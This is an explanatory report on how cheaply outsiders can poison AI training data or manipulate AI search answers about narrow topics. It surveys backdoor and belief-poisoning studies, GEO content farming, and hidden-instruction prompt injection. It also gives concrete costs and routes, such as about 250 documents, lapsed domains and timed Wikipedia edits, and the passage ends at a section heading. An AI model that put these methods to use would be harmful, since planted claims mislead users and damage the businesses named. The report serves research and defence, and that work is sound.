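# How cheaply small actors can change what AI systems say about narrow topics

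## How AI systems get their facts, and where outsiders can intervene

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer factual questions using the text that trained their language models and the web pages they look up when someone asks. Members of the public write much of both, so a business, campaign group or local politician who wants a different answer can try to change that text without direct access to the AI system. Security researchers call this poisoning when the target is training data. Marketers who target the web pages call their work generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that AI systems mention, cite or recommend it. Much of GEO is ordinary publicity, but some of it invents products, reviews and experts.

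How much an outsider can change depends heavily on how much has already been written about the topic. Thousands of independent pages discuss the safety of aspirin, and one more makes no difference. But a roofing firm in a small town may have only a website, some customer reviews and a directory entry, so one new page is a noticeable share of everything written about it.

Many people see these answers, though nobody has an exact count. In November 2026 Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion sixty days earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Fry. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that this total may include duplicates, since OpenAI's own research acknowledges that one person can have multiple accounts and devices. The total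 also includes people who only want help with tasks such as writing an email. For ChatGPT's search function alone, OpenAI reported an average of about 159.1 million monthly users in the European Union, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* dates that count to the six months ending in March 2026.

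People increasingly use chatbots to look things up. In a working paper covering 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard classed 24% of conversations in July 2025 as information-seeking, up from 14% a year earlier, Tech Digest reported. News is a smaller use. The Reuters Institute's survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets found that weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in 2026, according to the University of Oxford.

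### What the model knows before anyone asks

Suppose a homeowner asks a language model whether a local roofing firm is reliable. The model was trained in several stages, of which pretraining is the first and largest. During pretraining, the model processes a vast amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each next piece of text from the text before it. Each wrong prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and whatever improves prediction tends to stay. The weights come to hold facts that nobody entered by hand, such as the capital of France and, much more faintly, the link between a certain surname and roofing in a certain county.

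Models usually reproduce facts accurately when they recur across thousands of training documents. If a fact appeared on only three web pages, the model may fail to recall it or get it wrong, for example by confusing a firm with one of the same name in another state. The training data also ends at a fixed date, so if the firm changed hands last month, the model's weights cannot reflect it.

Post-training, the later stages of training, turns this text predictor into an assistant. The developer trains the model on example conversations and on judgements of its answers, until it replies to questions, follows instructions, declines some requests and uses tools such as a search engine. Post-training adds comparatively little knowledge about roofers. Here, it mainly affects whether the model replies that it lacks the information, guesses, or looks the firm up when its weights hold nothing useful.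 The more often the model looks things up, the more chances an outsider's web page has to influence its answers.

A question like the homeowner's is now likely to trigger a web search. According to IT之家, Fry said ChatGPT searches the web for questions about people, places and things, and for financial and health questions that need current information. Writing and coding requests don't count as searches, IT之家 reported. Neither do definitions and simple how-to requests, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称ChatGPT搜索量已达谷歌20%* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Verge. By that definition, Fry put ChatGPT's search volume at a fifth of Google's, but gave no source for the Google figure.

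In March 2026, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They put 120 questions in English and Chinese to ten AI systems with built-in search, asking for product comparisons, technical details, recent events, and other people's experiences and opinions. Depending on the system, between 80.8% and 100% of the questions produced an answer with citations; for ChatGPT the share was 98.3%. The researchers chose questions that call for outside evidence, so these rates do not carry over to chatbot use in general, but a question about a roofer's reliability resembles the ones they asked.

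### From the question to the answer

An AI search system looks up web pages when asked a question and writes one answer from them, usually with citations. Liu and colleagues describe the usual sequence, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation.

The system first rewrites the question into search queries, perhaps the firm's name with the town and the word "complaints". A search engine then returns pages that match. 凤凰网 reported that ChatGPT's search probably relies largely on Microsoft's Bing, combined with OpenAI's own index. Next, a program called a reranker scores the pages for relevance and credibility. Finally, the language model writes a reply from the selected passages and adds links.

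A planted page can be eliminated at any of these steps. It has to be in an index before the homeowner asks, because no system reads the whole web on demand. It then has to match the rewritten query, whose wording the page's author never sees, and score higher than other pages. That is hard when hundreds of pages compete, but much easier in a data void, a question for which little or no reliable material exists. Even a page that reaches the final step may be linked at the foot of the answer without contributing anything to the text.

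AI companies disclose little about how they choose sources, so Liu and colleagues had to infer the selection by posting pages and watching the answers. The model also interprets the retrieved passages using what it already learned in training about roofing, the town and the firm. In *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation of the Chinese trade in AI answers by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), Lian Yunbo, who heads an AI centre at a Chinese government research academy, compared manipulation to giving the AI a pre-stocked reference room. When a claim recurs often, in tidy form and from what look like many sources, Lian explained, the system readily turns it into something resembling a consensus.

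### Three places to write

An outsider can put text in front of an AI system at three points.

Outsiders can influence training through pages that developers later collect for a training corpus. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, count any attack on the training or fine-tuning of a language model as poisoning. They distinguish data poisoning, in which the attacker supplies text and the developer trains as usual, from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training procedure itself. Someone outside the company can carry out only data poisoning.

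Much of the research on poisoning concerns backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. Early experiments used meaningless strings such as "cf", which no homeowner would type into a question about a roof. A roofer who wanted to change what a model says about a competitor would need belief poisoning, which changes the model's answers in ordinary use, with no trigger. The often-quoted result that about 250 planted documents can change a model concerns a backdoor, and it does not show how many documents would change a belief.

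The search route uses pages that the system finds when a user asks a question. An outsider publishes something that looks like normal evidence, such as a review or a "best roofers" list, and waits for the system to retrieve it.

The instruction route, or prompt injection, uses text in a page or link that an AI system treats as an instruction rather than information. A page might contain words invisible to human visitors that tell any AI system to recommend a particular firm. A link might open an assistant with a request already typed in. This works because a language model receives the user's question, the developer's rules and the retrieved pages as one stream of text, and it can fail to distinguish between them. Hidden instructions on a web page still have to get through retrieval and ranking, as Liu and colleagues note, so they face the same competition there as an ordinary post.

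| Route | Delay | Persistence | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Usually months, until a developer collects the page and releases a model trained on it | Long; nobody can simply delete one page's influence from finished weights | Poor; the answer has no link back to the page |
| Search | From an hour to more than five days in tests by Liu and colleagues | While the page stays in the index, and sometimes for days after deletion | Fair; answers usually cite pages, and investigators can trace distinctive wording |
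| Instruction | Immediate, once the system reads the page or the user opens the link | Often a single conversation; longer if the system saves the instruction to a memory feature | Poor for the user; an investigator can inspect the page or link |

The training route is slow because a crawler must visit the page, the text must survive the developer's filters, and the developer must then train, test and release a model. Planted text can fail at each stage, and its chance of reaching the final corpus is called its inclusion probability. Once a model has trained on the text, its influence is hard to remove. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how well a poisoning attack keeps affecting a model under new conditions, including further training on clean data, which weakens some attacks but not others. To be certain the influence is gone, a developer has to find the planted documents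 and train again without them.

On the search route, AI systems can cite a new page within days of its publication. Liu and colleagues published 27 articles and queried the ten systems every day for 15 days. Among the systems that cited the articles, the first citation came between 24 hours and more than five days after publication. In a separate trial, the researchers paid a GEO service $14, and one system cited a planted page within an hour of its posting. The researchers deleted all 27 articles after the eleventh day. Citations fell, but several systems still cited the missing pages over the following four days, probably from cached copies or stale indexes.

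The same experiments show why outsiders' work is easier to trace when AI systems search the web. Each test page contained markers, which were invented phrases or numbers that had not appeared in any AI answer or web search beforehand. When a marker later appeared in an answer, the researchers knew where it came from. A model could in principle also learn a marker in training and repeat it, but that answer would not link to the source, and most developers do not publish their training data.

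Tracing still has limits. Wang Sheng, who runs the copyright department of the Chinese news site People's Daily Online, told 北京青年报 that the sources an AI system displays may not be all the sources that shaped its answer. Lian added that an answer that is skewed today may be normal tomorrow, which makes it hard for an injured party to collect evidence.

For someone with little money, the decisive difference between the two routes is probably feedback. Someone using the search route can post a page, ask the question, check the answer and revise the page the same week. GEO services work this way, testing a client's questions before and after publication. Someone who plants training text gets no such feedback for months, and may never learn whether the text reached the corpus. The two routes overlap because a page written for AI search can also end up in a later training corpus. Lian describes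 one result as "synthetic consensus", in which AI-written posts circulate, later systems retrieve, cite and train on them, and copies of a single claim come to look like agreement among many sources.

### One answer in place of a list

A conventional search engine would have given the homeowner a page of links. Businesses have manipulated such lists for decades, but a careful reader could still see that three of the top results repeated the same press release, that the glowing review was on an unfamiliar site, or that an entry was an advertisement.

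AI search summarizes its sources in a paragraph, which can hide how many there are and who wrote them. "Customers praise the firm's punctuality" reads the same whether it rests on forty customers or on one page by a relative of the owner. Readers can still check the links. In the test by Liu and colleagues, the systems' averages ranged from 6.5 to 52.2 citations per question, but a long list of citations can include many copies of one text.

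Few people seem to check the sources behind AI answers. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked the desktop browsing of American households from October 2024 to July 2025. A visit to an outside website accompanied 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. This comparison overstates how much less people check sources when they are looking for facts, because a session and a query are different units, people use ChatGPT for many things that need no website, and some sessions involved no web search. Survey evidence also suggests that few people check. According to The Decoder, the Reuters Institute found that only 4% regularly click through from AI-generated news to the original sources.

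A good AI system could improve on a list of links by detecting that every favourable page dates from the same week and warning the homeowner that there is little independent evidence. Whether it does depends on the developer's choices, and the homeowner cannot easily tell when it hasn't.

### The small-budget actor and three aims

A small-budget actor is a person or group with up to a few thousand dollars and no privileged access to any AI system or its data. This excludes anyone who can tamper with a training run or write directly into a search index, but includes the rival roofer, a residents' association and a candidate for the town council. The access condition follows the model Liu and colleagues used in their experiments, in which the publisher could register accounts on public platforms, post through the normal interface and question AI systems as any customer would. They also describe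 a better-equipped publisher who uses commercial tools to warm up accounts, coordinate posts and generate artificial engagement. Using these tools may break a platform's rules, but it requires no access to an AI company's systems and can fit a small budget.

Such actors want different things, and evidence about one aim is often a poor guide to another.

The most modest aim is to be mentioned, as when a roofer wants to appear in answers about roofers nearby. Wang Dingtao, of a digital-culture industry association in Beijing, told 北京青年报 that clients at first ask whether the AI can be made to mention their brand, and rarely ask for GEO by name. Many are smaller or newer brands that cannot afford advertising on the big platforms and that AI systems seldom mention without help.

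A more ambitious client wants to change how AI systems describe a subject, so that "mixed reviews" becomes "a trusted family business", or the reverse for a competitor. Someone can shift the description using only true statements, for example by republishing every genuine complaint about a firm and none of the praise. Zhang Dezhi of the China Advertising Association described to 北京青年报 how companies mass-produce false favourable material so that AI systems present a polished image instead of the bad news.

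The third aim is to get a false claim repeated, for instance that the roofer's rival lost its licence. In a case that came to light in China in March 2026, a company entered a made-up smart wristband into a GEO system, which wrote promotional articles and posted them online. Some AI systems then recommended the wristband. The aims can overlap, as they did here, because any mention of the wristband as a real product was a false claim.

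Mentions, changes in description and false claims need separate measurements. Researchers can measure mentions by asking a question repeatedly and counting how often the name comes up. To detect a change in description, they have to compare the wording of many answers before and after. For a false claim, they look for a marker in the text of the answer. Liu and colleagues count this separately from the citation rate, the share of answers that cite a planted page, because a system can cite a page without repeating any of its distinctive claims.

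## How many planted documents change a trained model

A roofer who wants language models to absorb a false story about a competitor needs to get enough copies of it into the training data. Researchers are fairly confident that planting a backdoor, which depends on a trigger, takes a few hundred documents, whatever the size of the model. They have only partial answers for claims about real subjects, but the number seems to depend heavily on how much accurate text the planted documents have to outweigh.

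### A fixed number instead of a fixed percentage

Until late 2025, researchers usually expressed the size of a poisoning attack as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, mostly assumes an attacker who controls 0.1% of it. Percentages make large models look safe because developers train bigger models on more text, so 0.1% soon becomes more than any ordinary outsider could write.

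Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The group came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (also called weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a standard ratio. The largest model's training data therefore contained about 260 billion tokens, more than twenty times as many as the smallest model's.

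The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and several hundred tokens of random gibberish. A model with this backdoor writes normally until the tag appears in a prompt, and then produces nonsense. The researchers measured this effect using perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, because the text was obviously damaged at that level.

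The backdoor failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, would have needed more than 5,000 documents to match the smallest.

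As training sets grow, outsiders have more places to plant text, while the amount they need stays about the same. But Anthropic, in its own account of the work, points out that attackers' main limitation is getting their text into a developer's training data at all, and that anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of a single page could make that page longer. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that placing 250 documents through web comments would mean posting on 100,000 to 1 million pages.

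### Other backdoors, and what later training does to them

Gibberish is an unusually simple behaviour, so Souly and colleagues tried others. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, resumed its pretraining from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Varying the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5% made little difference. Again, the attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

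The same held for fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones it took to create the backdoor. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the switch to German work more than 80% of the time at all three dataset sizes tested. The curves the researchers fitted to the fine-tuning results imply that the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so in practice it hardly grows at all. They warn that the exact formula is sensitive to the choice of data and method.

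These fine-tuning results are less relevant to a small-budget actor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) explains that an attack on post-training data requires access to a stage of development that ordinary web users cannot reach.

Post-training may also undo what outsiders planted earlier. Souly and colleagues took models with a backdoor that made them switch to German, and simulated safety training by teaching them to answer in English even when the question was in German. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and longer training of the same kind brought it almost to zero in Pythia. More pretraining on clean text also weakened the Pythia backdoor, but slowly.

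They did not put the gibberish backdoor through this test or use the kind of post-training that a commercial developer would. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived two standard stages of post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, but a backdoor meant to unlock harmful answers did not measurably survive. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. How often such a backdoor would still work in a finished assistant depends on the behaviour it triggers and on the developer's later training, and results so far are mixed.

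### Why a trigger is a special case

If every training document that contains a made-up tag follows it with gibberish, gibberish is the model's best prediction after that tag. Adding another hundred billion tokens of text about cooking, law and football doesn't change this, because none of that text contains the tag.

A claim about aspirin is in a very different position. Every accurate page on the subject pushes the model's predictions away from the planted claim. Suppose that *m* planted documents and *n* accurate ones complete the same statement in opposite ways. The planted share of the evidence is then *m*/(*m* + *n*). For 250 planted documents, with invented figures for the accurate ones, the shares look like this:

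| Subject | Accurate documents | Planted share of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger | 0 | 100% |
| A small-town roofing firm | 3 | 99% |
| A regional company | 1,000 | 20% |
| The safety of aspirin | 100,000 | 0.2% |

Real models do not keep tallies like this. They generalise from related text, and they need a minimum number of examples before they learn a pattern. In the gibberish experiment, 100 documents failed even though no other text competed with them. But the arithmetic shows how the same 250 documents could be enough to change a model's response to a tag while barely affecting what it says about aspirin. It also predicts that the effect of a planted claim should depend on the planted share of the text about that claim as well as on the number of documents, which experiments can check.

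The percentage of the training set that is corrupted does matter for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled fraction of the training text and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed the power law Δ ≈ *C*ε^*a*, where ε is the corrupted fraction, and *C* and *a* vary with the model and the length of its training. A few hundred documents are such a tiny fraction that they would do almost no harm by this measure, so a developer who checks only the model's overall quality would have no reason to suspect that it had learned a planted false claim.

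### Planting beliefs in models built from scratch

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test belief poisoning during pretraining. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from fake chats where a user asked for a comparison and the assistant always gave the planted answer. The comparisons covered 50 pairs of rival products, including printer brands and carmakers, and 50 factual questions for which the planted answer was wrong, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

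After post-training, the researchers asked about the same pairs in new wordings and compared the probabilities of two replies, one for each side. The poisoned models favoured the planted side more often than clean models did, for both products and facts.

The amount of planted text was large. A tenth of a percent of 100 billion tokens is 100 million tokens, or about a million for each comparison if they were spread evenly. That is more than twice the text in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, all of it promoting one simple preference. Zhang and colleagues tested smaller amounts only for making models produce gibberish, which still worked at 0.001% of the training data. For changing beliefs, they showed that one amount works, but the minimum could be far lower.

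In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted false medical articles into The Pile, a public collection of training text. They found that replacing just 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to produce medical errors. Their models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters and were trained on 31.4 billion and 104.7 billion tokens, so 0.001% is between about 314,000 and just over a million tokens. At an average of 600 tokens per false article, that is roughly 500 to 1,700 articles. Alber and colleagues had a commercial language model generate 50,000 of them for less than $100.

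The researchers measured how often models made harmful statements when completing ordinary phrases about the symptoms, risks or treatment of a condition. A somewhat higher rate of errors is compatible with the models giving the accurate version most of the time, which is a much weaker outcome than replacing one specific fact with another. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the idea of competing text than it may seem, even though medicine is among the best-documented subjects.

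The poisoned models also matched clean ones on standard medical tests, so those tests would not have exposed the problem. Checking the models' output against a structured database of medical knowledge caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but no comparable database exists for small-town roofers.

### When true and false statements compete

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) varied the balance between true and false statements. They took already trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, and continued their pretraining on statements about 52 well-established facts. The statements were written in several styles, including news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries.

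The "poison ratio" is the share of statements in this extra training that were false, not the share of everything the model had read. All of the statements concerned the tested facts. At a ratio of 0.1, for instance, one in ten statements about the fastest land animal would name the tiger, and the other nine would name the cheetah.

At that ratio, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. They gave it 27–33% of the time at 0.5 and more than 55% of the time at 0.9 or above. Even models trained only on false statements gave it at most about 64% of the time. Most of the remaining answers were either correct or matched neither version.

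The models' answers broadly followed the balance of true and false statements in the new material, but leaned toward the truth. When the two were equally common, the models gave the false answer less than a third of the time, probably because they had already seen the correct answers many times in their original training. Someone spreading a falsehood about a well-known subject has to outweigh that earlier training as well as any accurate text that appears alongside the false claim.

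In the same study, common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised or date-specific ones, although one might expect rarer facts to be easier to change. All 52 facts tested, such as the atomic number of gold, were the kind found in quizzes and school textbooks. The result is a reason to be careful about assuming that obscurity always helps the poisoner, but it is very weak evidence about a firm that appears on three web pages.

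Training on the poisoned data also made the models much worse at a test of common sense, whereas comparable training without poison caused only a modest decline. When asked the same questions in Russian, the models shifted less towards the planted answer and more often gave an unclear one.

### A false capital and the decisions that depend on it

All these tests use more or less direct questions about the planted claim. People often ask for something that depends on such a claim only indirectly, like a shortlist of roofers. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) examined how far a false fact affects a model's other answers. They continued training eight existing models with up to 48 billion parameters, inserting 1,000 false statements about each country's capital, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained a control version of each model with true statements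 in the same places.

On direct questions, the planted capital scored higher than the real one in 95.8–100% of cases, depending on the model.

The researchers then used the same models in a guessing game. A simple program has to find the capital of a given country among eight cards, each naming a city. It asks the model seven yes-or-no questions of the form "Is the capital one of these four cities?" and picks the card that best fits the replies. The correct replies for any two cards differ on four of the seven questions, so the program still picks the right card if only one reply is wrong.

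Here the program chose the planted capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with the control models. Overall accuracy fell more, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. When some replies point to Paris and others to Berlin, the program can choose a third city. The damage was therefore less predictable than the results of the direct questions suggested, and mostly didn't help someone who wanted the program to choose Berlin. A homeowner might get a planted falsehood when asking whether a firm has a licence, but no trace of it when asking which of five firms to call.

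Two of the smaller models were trained on 465 true statements about each capital as well as the false ones. With 500 false statements per capital, the false capital came out ahead in 54.5% of direct tests. With 1,000, it came out ahead every time. Doubling the false statements raised both their number and their share, so this comparison cannot separate the two effects, but a tipping point near equal numbers is what one would expect if true and false statements compete.

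Still, the balance of true and false statements isn't the only factor. In single runs with two larger models, of 8 billion and 9 billion parameters, 128 false statements per capital were enough to make the models favor the false answer in every direct test. Those models must have seen the correct capitals in a great many documents during their original training, but a short burst of false statements at the end outweighed them.

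Tian and Rizoiu also tried to repair poisoned models. Further training on text that left out the affected countries did not help. In one set of runs, answers naming the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the correct facts restored the direct answers. But where false statements had originally replaced the true ones, a model that now passed at least 96% of the direct tests found the right card in the game only 10.8% of the time, no better than chance. Clean models given the same corrective training found it 88.4% of the time. Where the false statements had been added alongside true ones, corrective training restored most of the accuracy in the game.

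### A misleading story about bushfires

The capitals are artificial, so the researchers added a case with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, and charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts falsely claimed that the police had arrested more than 180 arsonists.

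Tian and Rizoiu continued training a Qwen model on neutral text mixed with 100 short passages from the misleading posts. They made three such models and asked each for 12 summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers, 15 contained the claim that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text alone and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Most of the questions did not mention arson, and those questions produced 13 of the 15 false answers. The three models gave 2, 5 and 8 false answers out of 12.

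Only 7 of the 15 repeated the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133 arrests. In a follow-up, the researchers changed the number and the wording separately and found that the word "arrests" caused the false claims. Answers falsely claimed arson arrests 58.3% of the time when the passages gave the correct number, 24, but the wrong description, and never when the passages said 183 but described the charges accurately. A distinctive number is therefore a less reliable marker for training than for AI search, because a trained model can repeat the false story without the original number.

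In a further test, giving the models accurate information in the prompt removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers. An AI search system can correct a false claim this way only if it finds an accurate page, and for some subjects its sources will all come from one side.

Almost anybody could write one hundred passages. In this experiment, though, they made up 1.76% of a very short period of training at the end of a model's development. For the two smaller models tested on capitals, false documents made up 21–35% of the text. An outsider's posts would be scattered through trillions of tokens, with months of other training around them. Neither result shows how many web pages would have the same effect on a new model trained from scratch.

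### The case that matters most has no measurement

Changing what a model says about a little-known firm is more like teaching it a made-up trigger than like changing what it says about aspirin. Very little text competes with a planted claim about the firm, and the model starts with almost no information about it. If the experiments on triggers are a good guide, a few hundred documents might be enough, even for a very large model.

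That guess could be wrong in either direction. Many firms share a surname or a common word with others, so text about their namesakes could weaken the effect of the planted documents. A developer may also have trained its assistant to admit when it lacks information about obscure businesses, so the model could learn the planted claim but rarely repeat it. On the other hand, a short factual claim may be easier to learn than several hundred tokens of gibberish, so fewer documents might be enough.

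None of these experiments establishes how many planted documents it takes to change what a model says about a narrow topic. Souly and colleagues varied the number of documents and trained models from scratch, but planted no beliefs. Zhang and colleagues planted beliefs at a single dose, about famous companies and textbook facts. Churina and colleagues and Tian and Rizoiu varied the dose, but in existing models and on subjects well covered in their training data. The largest model trained from scratch in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic states that it is unclear whether the number of documents needed stays constant for larger models or more complex behaviours.

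To find the threshold, researchers would have to invent an obscure firm, publish or insert a handful of ordinary documents about it, add different numbers of false ones, and put models of several sizes through full pretraining and post-training. Only a few companies can afford to do this at the scale of the leading models. Zhang and colleagues have suggested a similar experiment, in which developers deliberately put different amounts of harmless backdoor data into their own large training runs and see which backdoors survive. Developers could use false documents about an invented firm just as well.

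## How much planted text reaches a model's training data

Researchers who test poisoning usually put the planted documents straight into the training set. An outsider has to publish them on the web, wait for a crawler (a program that copies web pages) to collect them, and get them past the developer's filters. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf et al.) estimates the chance of success at about 0.13% for each web page where an outsider tries to leave a comment. Most of the failures are pages with no comments, which an outsider can skip.

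### Lapsed domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two cheap ways to get material into well-known datasets.

One attack worked on image datasets, which their makers distributed as lists of links with captions. Users had to download the pictures from the original websites, and some of those sites' domain names had expired. A stranger could register the names and serve different pictures. The researchers calculated that for $60 a year, someone could control 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, though not their captions. They registered some of these domains and logged the visitors. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have tampered with, but they served only an error message. They also found no sign that anyone had already used the attack maliciously.

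The other method used Wikipedia, which publishes downloadable copies of its articles on a fixed schedule. The copying software went through the articles in a predictable order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually tell to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. Someone who inserted a false sentence shortly before then could get it into the permanent copy even if an editor soon removed it from the live page. The researchers estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles, and for a median of 8.2% across the language editions they analysed. They made no edits, and they did not account for the bans and rate limits that would stop anyone from editing on that scale.

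Six of the image datasets now come with checksums, which reveal whether a picture has changed. Buying lapsed domains was never much use for altering existing text corpora, because most of these start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that stores the pages themselves. Buying a domain does not change a page the archive has already saved.

Wikipedia has also become a much smaller part of the training data. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues combined the 6.5% estimate with Wikipedia's 4.3% share of the training data for Olmo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and concluded that an outsider could poison up to 0.27% of that data. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later version, Wikipedia and Wikibooks supply 0.04% of that model's main pretraining data. The same calculation now gives about 0.003%. The developers also used a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, so no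 later edit could have reached the model this way.

### What developers do to web pages now

Ordinary web pages make up 76.1% of the tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining data. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Filtering with simple rules and a language check left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion. After a further selection by topic and quality, the final mix contained 3.15 billion, about 1.2% of the original documents. An individual page's chance of inclusion was higher than 1.2%, because repeated crawls had saved many copies of the same pages.

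Another open project, *K2-V2* (2025), put 99 Common Crawl snapshots through similar steps. The largest AI companies publish far less about their data, and some run their own crawlers.

Developers also reuse each other's datasets. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12.5 trillion tokens, roughly 70% of which came from Nemotron, a family of public datasets. A planted page that gets past one team's filters can therefore end up in the training data of several models.

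Many websites now ask crawlers to stay away. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry standards body IPTC, found that 41.3% of the sites surveyed disallowed Common Crawl's crawler. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), which examined the million most visited websites, warns that politically hyperpartisan sources are relatively over-represented. If careful publishers opt out more often than careless ones, planted claims will face less competition from accurate text.

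### The chance that a comment gets through

Graf and colleagues studied comments because they let a stranger add text to somebody else's page. They assumed an outsider who posts in bulk with automated software and does not know which pages a developer will use. They divided the inclusion probability into three parts, each measured on the pages that remain after the one before:

inclusion probability = P(page accepts outside text) × P(text is captured) × P(text survives filtering)

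Their measurements give 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%. For 100,000 pages, the losses look like this:

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| The planted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| The page passes general rules | 28.8% | 704 |
| The page passes the English check | 40.4% | 284 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

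The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl snapshot. The researchers worked on saved copies to avoid harming real sites. They replaced existing comments with planted questions and answers that averaged 37.5 words, then ran the program that Olmo 3's developers used to separate a page's main text from menus and other clutter. The program discarded more than a quarter of the planted comments.

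The general rules remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short or too long, or have too many symbols or too much repetition. The next check keeps only pages that a small language-identification model rates as more than 65% likely to be English and that contain at least two very common English words. This check rejects many good pages in other languages, so 0.13% is an estimate for an English corpus.

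The quality filter scores a page by comparing it with examples of good and bad text, and does not check whether the page is true. For Olmo 3, the good examples included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations from an online forum, and the bad ones came from a general collection of web pages. The score a page needs to pass depends on its topic.

These filters accept or reject whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed all the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted comments, a difference the researchers did not consider significant. They also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve the pass rate.

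A further filter for duplicate documents removed nothing, presumably because each comment was on a different page. Olmo 3's own developers also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, so a long post copied across many sites would have been less likely to stay in the training data.

### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues found that buying ads doesn't work as a way to plant text in training data, even though ad networks automatically place ads on thousands of pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, before the browser runs the code that fetches the ads. Among more than a million ad slots in the archive, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text ad.

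Some crawlers run a page's code, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages that way. Most ad slots then filled, but 75.9% held the ad in a frame whose contents the browser keeps separate from the rest of the page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but none of it was written by advertisers. About two-thirds was Google's automatic topic suggestions, and the rest was stray code.

The test did not cover sponsored articles and other ads that a publisher approves and places itself. These ads can appear as ordinary text, and nobody has measured how often they reach training data.

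### Rewriting keeps the claim and loses the gibberish

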